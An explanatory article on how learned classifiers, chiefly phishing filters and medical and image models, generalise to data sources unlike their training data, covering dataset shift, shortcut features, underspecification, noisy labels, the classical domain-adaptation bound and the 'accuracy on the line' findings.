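# Generalisation of learned classifiers across data distributions: testing models on sources unlike their training data

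## What does it mean to test a classifier on a new source?

A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as phishing or legitimate for an email, or malicious or harmless for a program. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples and usually test it on held-out examples from the same collection. In use, it classifies inputs from other sources, such as another company's mail or next year's malware. It often scores lower on these inputs, and the classifier that did best on the original test may not do best on them. Machine-learning researchers call the ability to keep performing well on such inputs out-of-distribution generalisation.

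Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, tested mail filters on messages from sources they had not been trained on. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, on a corpus built around the mail of the energy company Enron. On the 30% of messages kept for testing, it reached an F1 of 0.96, where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a filter misses phishing or flags legitimate mail. The same filter scored 0.51 on SpamAssassin, a public collection from the early 2000s, and 0.43 on Ling, the archive of an academic mailing list with spam mixed in. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored higher but also dropped, from 0.99 on Enron to 0.60 on SpamAssassin and 0.58 on Ling. The ranking of the models changed as well. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, beat the older naive Bayes method on Enron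 by 0.98 to 0.95 but lost to it on Ling by 0.44 to 0.60.

A source is a dataset, site, network, hospital or period from which somebody collected examples in one way. Enron, SpamAssassin and Ling are three such sources. Each source has a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probabilities with which inputs x and labels y occur together there. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, define a "domain" as this joint distribution. They also describe an early experiment by Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier for pictures of people scored 99.6% on its own dataset and 11.8% on another.

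Public email corpora have very different distributions. *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models* (2026) reports that classifiers could identify which of six corpora a message came from with 97 to 98% accuracy. Dates, headers and other corpus-specific details are easy to learn and can become shortcut features, which predict the label in one source but not in another.

### What an ordinary test set estimates

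Let f be the classifier, and let the loss be 1 when f(x) differs from the true label y and 0 when it matches. The expected error of f under a distribution P is

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

R_P(f) is the average loss of f over all the pairs that P would produce, weighted by probability. We can't compute it directly because we don't know P, but we can estimate it by averaging the loss over a test set of n pairs from P that played no part in building f. The expected value of that average is R_P(f), and the average tends to get closer to it as n grows. With 10,000 test messages and a true error of 3%, the estimate will usually be within about a third of a percentage point of the true error.

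All of this concerns P, but another organisation's mail follows a different distribution Q. The error there is R_Q(f) = E_Q[loss(f(x), y)], which averages the same loss with different weights on the messages. Suppose a filter errs on 1% of internal mail and 40% of newsletters. At a company where 95% of mail is internal and the rest is newsletters, the overall error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. At a company where newsletters make up 60%, it is about 24%, even though the filter's error on each kind of mail is the same. A bigger test set from the first company would only have made the 3% estimate more precise. If that company received no newsletters, its test set would contain no information about the 40% error.

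Cross-validation does not avoid this problem. It makes better use of a small collection of data. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide for users of that Python library, describes the usual k-fold version, which splits the data into k equal parts, trains on k−1 of them, and tests on the remaining one, repeating until every part has been the test set once. The result is the average of the k scores. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) gives the condition under which held-out data can stand in for new data: the examples must be independent draws from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.).

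Either half of that condition can fail. Independence fails when near-copies of a message appear in both the training and test data. DataPhish 2025, a recent email collection, holds 3,075 original messages in four versions each, one written by a human and three rewritten by language models. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found in *CyberCane* that under a random split, 96% of the test messages had another version of the same original in the training data. An earlier version of their detector, which compares each message with known phishing, caught 99.7% of the phishing messages that had another version in the training data and 82.1% of those that did not.

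The other half, that all the data come from one distribution, fails as soon as the filter is used on a new source. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (Afendras and Markatou, 2016) defines the error in this situation as the expected loss when the rule is learned from source l and the test case comes from a different source j. With eight sources there are 64 errors, including the eight where l and j are the same, and ordinary cross-validation within each source estimates only those eight. Pajola and colleagues measured all 64 combinations for six kinds of model, using F1 instead of error, and so found the Enron filter's score of 0.43.

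### How two distributions can differ

A joint distribution P(x, y) can be factored as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) organised the inconsistent terminology for dataset shift by which factor changes between training and test data.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y|x) stays the same. Both companies would give a message the same label, but they receive different messages. Hakim and colleagues came close to isolating this shift by holding the phishing fixed and changing only the legitimate mail. They trained filters with the Ling archive as the legitimate mail and set them to flag 1% of such mail. The better of two filters flagged 58.4% of legitimate messages in the broader mailing-list traffic of a 2008 corpus called CEAS. When trained on CEAS and tested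 on Ling, it flagged 0.3%. A plausible explanation is that CEAS covered most of what Ling contained.

**Label shift**, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, phishing and legitimate emails may look the same as before but arrive in different proportions. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on equal parts spam and legitimate mail, then used on real mail, of which 10% was spam. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given message is spam fall by a factor of nine. A message with an 80% probability of being spam in the training mixture has a probability of about 31% in the real inbox.

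**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same, so the same input now has a different correct label. For example, a nightly scan of every machine on a network is routine at a hospital whose security team runs one, but a sign of intrusion at a firm that doesn't run such scans. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) links this kind of shift to classes whose definition depends on a frame of reference, and "unauthorised" is surely such a class.

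A real change of source seldom involves only one of these shifts. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restricted covariate shift to problems where the input determines the label, and label shift to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. They considered problems where both factors change at once impossible to solve at the time. Concept shift, a change in P(y|x), can only be identified for inputs x that occur in both sources. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the two sets of inputs do not overlap. Two companies rarely receive the same email word for word, so whether they would label emails the same way is partly an assumption about which messages count as alike.

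Some of the disagreement comes from the people who label. Pajola and colleagues observe that the popular corpora often label spam as phishing, though a vacation offer and a theft of passwords are very different things. Researchers have handled the point in incompatible ways:

- *PhishSigma++* (2026) counts SpamAssassin's spam as malicious, on the ground that its urgency and payment lures would contaminate the benign side.
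- Hakim and colleagues leave the same spam out of their main test because it is not phishing.
- *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) makes spam a third class of its own.

A filter trained under one labelling policy will score lower under another, even if it misreads no messages. This may have happened in the grid of results from Pajola and colleagues. Two large language models that had not been trained on any of the eight corpora scored at least 0.86 on seven of them, but only 0.53 and 0.56 on the last, a 2024 collection. Pajola and colleagues suspect that this collection is either very unlike the others or wrongly labelled in places. Somebody has to read the messages to find out which, because either problem could produce a low score on a new source.

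### Reading a detector's scores

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a filter processes 1,000 messages, 100 of them malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of malicious messages that the filter flags, here 90/100 or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign messages that it flags, 18/900 or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are malicious, 90/108 or about 83%, and it depends on how common attacks are as well as on the filter. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.87. Accuracy is 97.2%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a filter that flagged nothing would get 90%.

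Comparing F1 across sources takes some care, because a filter that flags every message scores higher when a larger share of the mail is malicious. By the class counts that Pajola and colleagues list, such a filter would score 0.64 on Enron, 0.45 on SpamAssassin and 0.27 on Ling. The Enron filter's 0.51 on SpamAssassin is therefore only 0.06 better than flagging everything, while its lower score of 0.43 on Ling is 0.16 better.

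The AUC (area under the curve, or AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious input gets a higher score than a random benign one. If two malicious messages score 0.9 and 0.6 and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the malicious message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 flags one malicious message and no benign ones. If every score rose by 0.1, as might happen on a new source, the AUC would still be 5/6 because the order is unchanged, but the filter would also flag one of the three benign messages.

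Hakim and colleagues found the same problem on real mail when they set several trained filters to a 1% FPR on older public corpora and ran them on DataPhish 2025. One filter, which compares a message's similarity to known phishing with its similarity to known legitimate mail, had a near-perfect AUC of 0.989 on the new data, but its FPR was 22.5%. Both figures are needed to see that the filter still separated phishing from legitimate mail well and needed a new threshold rather than replacement.

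### Accuracy, unfamiliarity and attack

People who ask whether a classifier "works out of distribution" may mean any of three things. One is the classifier's accuracy on a new source, R_Q(f) for some fixed Q.

Another question is whether a system can notice that an input is unfamiliar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines this task as spotting test samples from a distribution other than the training one. This is different from classifying the input correctly. A phishing email that copies a bank's monthly notice looks familiar but is malicious, while the first message from a new supplier looks unfamiliar but is harmless. A system that flagged every email at a new company as unfamiliar could detect novelty perfectly and still be useless as a mail filter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls generalisation and detection "fundamentally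 different goals" and suggests that under mild covariate shift many users would rather have a sensible prediction than an alarm. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees slightly, arguing that some altered inputs are so damaged that any prediction is untrustworthy and should be discarded. Both papers more or less accept that when to discard a prediction depends on how the system is used.

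The last is resistance to an attacker who adapts. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers have traditionally studied this separately from unfamiliar inputs. There is no fixed Q, because the attacker picks inputs after seeing how f behaves. If A(x) is the set of changes an attacker can make to x, the relevant error is E_P[max loss(f(x′), y)], with the maximum over all x′ in A(x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that such an attacker can cause any kind of shift.

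Good results on new text do not show that a filter will withstand attackers who adapt to it. In tests by Hakim and colleagues, phishing rewritten by language models did not reduce the trained filters' recall, but nobody had tuned the rewrites to evade those filters. The same work describes an easier attack. A detector that condenses a whole email into one list of numbers averages over all its text, so an attacker can append harmless paragraphs until the phishing part has little effect on the score. Scoring each segment separately prevents this. A corpus of old mail would probably not expose the weakness, because its senders never had to get past this filter.

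## Why can the best classifier on its training data lose elsewhere?

Ordinary training searches for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training pairs, it looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This sum depends only on predictions and labels. If reading an email's date corrects 20 more training mistakes than reading its text, the rule that reads dates has the lower loss, whether or not dates will predict phishing at another company. Training therefore does not distinguish shortcut features, such as the date, from core features, which relate to the label in the same way in every source considered.

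*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of camels and cows. The camels almost always stand on sand and the cows on grass, so background colour alone gives high accuracy. The classifier then mistakes a cow on a beige background for a camel. More photographs of the same kind would not help. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that the relation between feature and label stays fixed within a single source, so data from that source can't be used to identify which features are shortcuts. In film reviews, for example, a director's name predicts praise during the years when that director's films are popular.

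### An example with three cues

Suppose half of all messages are phishing and a filter uses three yes-or-no cues. The two core cues are whether the message asks for login details and whether its link leads away from the sender's site. Each is correct for 85% of messages in every source. The third cue, the date, is a shortcut that helps because most of the phishing in the training collection is newer than the legitimate mail. It is correct for 95% of messages in training and 40% in a new source. Among messages with the same label, the three cues err independently.

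Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the core cues and the date on the training data. A core cue multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the date multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Two core cues that agree multiply the odds by about 32, which outweighs the date, while two that disagree cancel out, leaving only the date. The rule with the lowest training error therefore follows the core cues when they agree and the date when they don't.

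A rule that doesn't use the date must settle disagreements another way, such as always following the first core cue, and it gets half of them right. The table shows the share of all mail that each rule classifies correctly.

| Core cues | Share of mail | Core cues only, either source | With date, training source | With date, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72.25% | 72.25% | 72.25% | 72.25% |
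| Both wrong | 2.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disagree | 25.5% | 12.75% | 24.2% | 10.2% |
| Total | 100% | 85% | 96.5% | 82.5% |

The rule that uses the date leads by 11.5 points on the training data, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects it, but it trails by about 2.5 points on the new source. This is a ranking reversal, in which the classifier that does better on in-distribution (ID) data does worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

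The reversal occurs only if the shortcut becomes worse than a coin toss in the new source, not just weaker than in training. If the date is right for a share s of messages there, the rule that uses it scores 72.25% + 25.5% × s, while the core cues alone score 72.25% + 12.75% = 85%. The two scores are equal at s = 50%, and the rule with the date loses only below that. At s = 60% it still wins, by 87.6% to 85%, although its lead is much smaller than in training. When s is between 50% and 95%, the rule with the date has a generalisation gap, meaning that its ID score exceeds its OOD score, but it is still the better filter.

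A small change in the training data can change which rule performs best on it. If the date had been right for 97% of training messages instead of 95%, its odds of about 32.3 to 1 would have slightly outweighed the combined odds of two core cues that agreed. The best training rule would then have used the date alone, scoring 97% in training and 40% in the new source.

Real features seldom divide so neatly into core and shortcut. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the label is a number y and z is a nuisance variable, meaning its relation to the label changes between sources. The model's inputs are x₁, which is y − z plus noise, and x₂, which is y + z plus noise. In the training source z is close to y, so x₂ is close to 2y and x₁ is mostly noise, and a model trained there relies on x₂. In the new source z is close to −y, so x₂ is mostly noise. They prove that the best predictor from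 the training source does worse in the new source than one that ignores the inputs. Yet the sum x₁ + x₂ equals 2y plus noise in every source, so it is a core feature even though neither input is one by itself. A developer who deleted x₂ as a suspected shortcut would lose that core feature too.

### How collecting data creates shortcuts

The date predicts phishing in the example because of how the collection was assembled. Developers often combine an archive of attacks with a separate archive of harmless data, and they often build collections of malicious prompts for language models the same way. If each archive contains only one class, anything that identifies the archive also gives the label. As noted earlier, classifiers can tell email corpora apart almost perfectly, so a filter trained on one purely malicious corpus and one purely benign one could score almost perfectly without learning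 anything about phishing. Cross-validation on the pooled mail would not expose this, because every fold contains mail from both corpora.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) used a game called "Name That Dataset" to test how recognisable image datasets were. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections then popular in object recognition to guess which collection an image came from. It was right for 39% of test images, against 8% by chance, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Subject matter explains part of this, since some collections had more street scenes and others more single objects. But when they used only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One collection had more side views, and another had many racing cars.

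These differences hurt classifiers trained to find images containing cars. Torralba and Efros scored them by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The mean score was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Both are well above the chance level of about 5% for their test sets of 50 car images and 1,000 others.

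Some of the problem came from the images without cars. In a related test, locating cars within images, the test cars came from one collection but the background examples came from all six. The score of a detector trained on the SUN09 collection fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, and the scores of two others fell by similar proportions. The same problem could easily affect security data, where the benign examples are a small sample of everything a detector should not flag.

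Identifying which dataset an image came from did not get harder with much larger datasets. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) used three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network identified the right collection for 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% by chance, and even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

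Researchers still disagree about what the networks recognised. Liu and He thought it was more than technical traces, because accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they altered colours, added noise or blurred the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the accuracy comes from image size. The collections' images differ in original size, so shrinking them all to one size leaves different traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image further and then enlarged it, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also generated meaningless textures at a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp.

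Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ little in content, because grouping images by content, without the dataset labels, recovered the right collection only 47% of the time. This conclusion seems a bit too strong, since such grouping finds the most prominent divisions, perhaps between animals and buildings, and can miss subtler differences between datasets. A linear classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%, although those features may also retain some traces of image size. The dispute matters less to someone training a detector, because the detector can use a resizing trace that no human can see as a shortcut just as well as a visible difference.

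### When the hospital predicts the disease

A recognisable source becomes a shortcut only when the sources contain different shares of each class. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They tested it externally on images from an Indiana hospital network, where 1.0% had the label. A separate network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images.

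On test images pooled from the two training hospitals, the pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled AUC is higher because it also includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. Given the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital, nearly three-quarters of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

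The pooled network's score dropped to 0.815 in Indiana, but the networks trained on NIH data alone and Mount Sinai data alone scored lower there, at 0.725 and 0.756. Although the pooled test score was inflated, there is no sign that pooling the hospitals was a mistake. The pooled network may still have been the best of the three, but the confidence intervals are wide because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

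Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut directly. They built five groups of 20,000 patients, changing only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Every group drew half its patients from each hospital and had 5% pneumonia overall.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
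| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The ranking in Indiana is the exact reverse of the ranking at the training hospitals. This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflates the internal score, but weaker evidence that it also lowers the external score. The Indiana intervals for the first and last rows overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730), and the five networks had different internal test sets, because each set had the same uneven split as that network's training patients.

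The network detected the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but removing them would not have solved the problem because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images by hand. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions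 on the generalizability*, report that the AUC of a COVID-19 classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, though a drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut.

### Shortcuts and memorised test items

A classifier can also get an inflated score because its training data included the test items or near-copies of them, as with the rewritten emails in DataPhish 2025. Deleting duplicates fixes this problem but does not stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. Testing on new data from the same source can distinguish the two faults. A filter that has memorised its test messages will do worse on next week's mail from the same company, while one that relies on a shortcut will do just as well on that mail and fail only when it is used at another company.

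Liu and He separated memorisation from learning real patterns by making three fake datasets, all random samples from YFCC. No real pattern distinguishes these samples, so a network can learn which sample an image came from only by memorising individual images. With up to 10,000 images per sample and no random alterations to the images during training, the network classified every training image correctly. On held-out images it scored about 33%, the same as guessing. With 100,000 images per sample, it could not fit even the training images.

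With the real datasets, accuracy on held-out images instead rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 84.7% with a million. This is because shortcuts become easier to learn with more data, while memorising becomes harder. Memorisation can't explain the X-ray results either, because Zech and colleagues kept the training and test patients separate and ended training when performance on a third group of patients stopped improving.

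### Equal scores, different rules

In the three-cue example, the training source favours the wrong filter, but often it favours none of the candidates. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many classifiers that score equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently in use. These classifiers may differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

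Adding a fourth cue to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the training source, the name of the mail server always indicates the same label as the date. When the core cues disagree, one filter uses the date and another uses the server name. They make the same prediction for every message from the training source, so both score 96.5% there, however large the test set. If the date is right for 40% of messages in a new source and the server name for 80%, the first filter scores 82.5% there and the second about 93%.

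Exact ties like this are rare in real data, but near ties are common, and a test set of ordinary size can't distinguish classifiers whose true error rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. An ID test is still useful for discarding bad classifiers, but choosing among the top scorers requires data from another source or outside knowledge of which features will still predict the label there.

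### Noisy labels

When some training labels are wrong, higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy across a whole group of classifiers. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, attribute this to networks fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. Core features indicate the true label, so they can't help a network fit a false one. The network has to use nuisance features instead, which are properties that have no bearing on the label but happen to set the mislabelled examples apart, such as an odd phrase in one email.

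Small weights on nuisance features can matter more in a new source than in the training source. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score Σ wᵢxᵢ, flags an input if the score is positive, and has learned weights of +0.05 or −0.05 on 100 nuisance features. On new inputs from the training source, the contributions of these features largely cancel out. Suppose that in another source each of them shifts by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the classifier no longer flags inputs that would have scored between 0 and 1.25 without the shift, even though their core features are unchanged.

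Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, τ and M the sizes of their smallest and largest weights, γ a measure of how strongly the average shift opposes the weights, σ the spread of the shift, and C the highest positive score. If C is at most τγk, the shift reverses the prediction for any positively classified input with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

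Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The probability approaches 1 as k grows, other things being equal. More training data can increase k, because the same rate of labelling errors produces more wrong labels to fit. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

The theorem requires a shift that opposes the learned weights. In the simulations, the researchers used the trained model's own weights to set the direction of the shift, which resembles an attack more than a move to a new source. When they made the shift nearly perpendicular to the weights, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together again. They did not tailor the shift to a particular model in their image experiments, so these experiments are better evidence about ordinary changes of source.

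One of these used Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits below five from the rest, and colour serves as the shortcut. The researchers trained networks of different widths until each made no training errors, then tested them on digits whose colour had a different relation to the label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

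The other experiment used satellite images in five classes, such as military facilities. For 90% of the training images the region of the world matched the class, which made region a shortcut, and the OOD test used images from a later period. They trained about 400 networks under several conditions:

- With label noise at a rate of 50% and networks that fit every training label, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related.
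- With clean labels, the relation was positive, even though the shortcut was still there.
- With noisy labels but networks that did not fit all of them, for example because training stopped early, the relation was positive but weaker.
- With noisy labels and no link between region and class, there was almost no relation.

In this experiment, the negative relation appeared only with wrong labels, a network that fitted them all, and a shortcut. The 50% noise rate is very high, and the errors were random, whereas errors in security data are often systematic. For example, a corpus may label all its spam as phishing, and a filter can learn that error from ordinary features without memorising anything. It's therefore unclear how often this mechanism affects real detectors. It also isn't the only cause of a negative relation, as Teney and colleagues found such relations on real datasets.

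### The classical error bound

Learning theory does offer a guarantee for new sources. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier f in a given class,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

As before, P is the training source and Q the new one. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q. The distance d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), that any single classifier h in the class achieves over both sources. The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from a finite sample.

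To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On Q, the error of f is at most the error of h* plus the share of inputs on which f and h* disagree. By the definition of d, that share is at most ½ d(P, Q) larger under Q than under P. Under P, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the share there is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

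When d and λ are both small, a low ID error carries over to the new source. Ben-David and colleagues mention a spam filter trained on one group of users and applied to a new user, where λ should be small because people mostly agree on what spam is. The distance d is often the problem. They show how to estimate a simpler distance by training a classifier to tell the sources apart. If its error rate is e on each source, the simpler distance is 2(1 − 2e), and d is at least this large for any class that includes a rule flagging nothing. Two corpora that a classifier can tell apart with 98% accuracy therefore have a d of at least 1.92, where the maximum is 2. The bound on OOD error is then at least 96%, which is too high to be useful.

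Even when the bound is tighter, it does not rule out a ranking reversal. Its last two terms are the same for every classifier in the class, so it ranks them as the ID test does. In the three-cue example, if the class contains every possible rule on the three cues, ½ d is 0.385 and λ is 0.211. The bound then limits the new-source error to 63% for the rule that uses the date and 75% for the rule that uses only the core cues. The actual errors are about 17.5% and 15%, so the rule with the lower limit has the higher error.

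The bound also holds from Q to P, so a large enough lead on ID data would rule out a reversal. The lead would have to exceed twice the sum of the last two terms, which is 119 percentage points in this example, and no lead can exceed 100. Estimating λ also requires labelled data from the new source, and anyone with enough of it can test both filters on it.

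## Does a higher score on familiar data predict a higher score on new data?

The classical error bound allows ranking reversals but doesn't measure how common they are. To find out, researchers train many classifiers on one source, score each on held-out data from that source and on data from another, and plot the two scores against each other. If the points lie along a rising line, the in-distribution (ID) score is a good guide to which classifier will do best out of distribution (OOD).

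Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted accuracy on new data against accuracy on familiar data for more than 3,000 image models, from neural networks of many designs to older methods such as random forests. For many pairs of familiar and new sources, the points lay very close to a rising line, a pattern researchers now call "accuracy on the line".

### How tight the lines are

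Miller and colleagues plotted accuracies on a probit scale. This replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to about 61%. The lines have the form

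Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

One of the tightest linear relationships is between accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a second test set made by repeating the original collection procedure. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with slope a = 0.946 and intercept b = −0.309 to 50 models on this pair. On that line, a model that scores 80% on ImageNet scores about 69% on ImageNet-V2, and one that scores 70% scores about 57%. Both lose more than ten points, but the better model stays ahead. Any tight rising line preserves the ranking, however far accuracy falls, so a large generalisation gap is not in itself evidence that the ranking has reversed.

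R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, and an R² of 1 means a perfect fit. The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' R² values. The last column converts each value into the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher ID score also has the higher OOD score. The conversion, ½ + arcsin(√R²)/π, assumes that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution.

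| Training source → new source | Models | R² | Chance of same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) → CINIC-10 (same classes, other photographs) | 949 | 0.991 | 97% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 → worst-scoring region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 | 96% |
| Wildlife cameras → cameras at new sites, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 | 89% |
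| Wildlife cameras → cameras at new sites, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 76% |

A developer usually chooses among the best few models, whose scores are close together, so they are more likely than a random pair to swap places on new data. With an R² of 0.996, a typical model departs from the line by about 6% of the standard deviation of the OOD scores. With an R² of 0.881, the departure is about a third of a standard deviation, which could easily reorder the top five.

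How people trained the models had surprisingly little effect on the lines. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes made a difference. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual line, while those trained further on the wildlife photographs followed a different one.

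Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without further training. Nothing in these models' training favoured the original CIFAR-10 test set over a later reproduction of it. They still scored lower on the reproduction, but the gap was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. So part of the usual drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself, and part from the new images being harder.

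### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the line can be derived algebraically. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yμ + noise, where μ is a list of d numbers and the noise in each is normal with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x and is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

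Now suppose the new source replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. The classifier's probit accuracy there is

(α/γ) × (probit accuracy in the training source) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is the classifier's departure from that line. It is small when d is large because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. If d is 100,000, β is 0.5, and γ and σ are both 1, the departure is below 0.005 with at least 95% probability.

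All of this assumes that Δ is unrelated to θ. A shortcut can break that assumption. If a feature predicts the label in training but the relationship reverses in the new source, the shift points against the learned weights and does the most harm to the classifiers that relied most on that feature. The theorem on noisy labels by Sanyal and colleagues assumes such a shift. The two theories make opposite predictions because they make different assumptions about the shift's direction, and only data can show which assumption fits a real change of source.

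The model also requires the noise to keep the same shape. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the test images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

The ID score can predict the OOD score well even when the shift is large. With artificial fog added to the CIFAR-10 test images, it did so almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.990. A classifier could presumably tell the foggy images from the clear ones easily, so the distance d(P, Q) in the classical bound would be very large and the bound would be useless here.

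### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The OOD test uses images from a hospital that is not in the training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

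Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining removed this spread, but randomly altering the training images reduced it a lot. This looks like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

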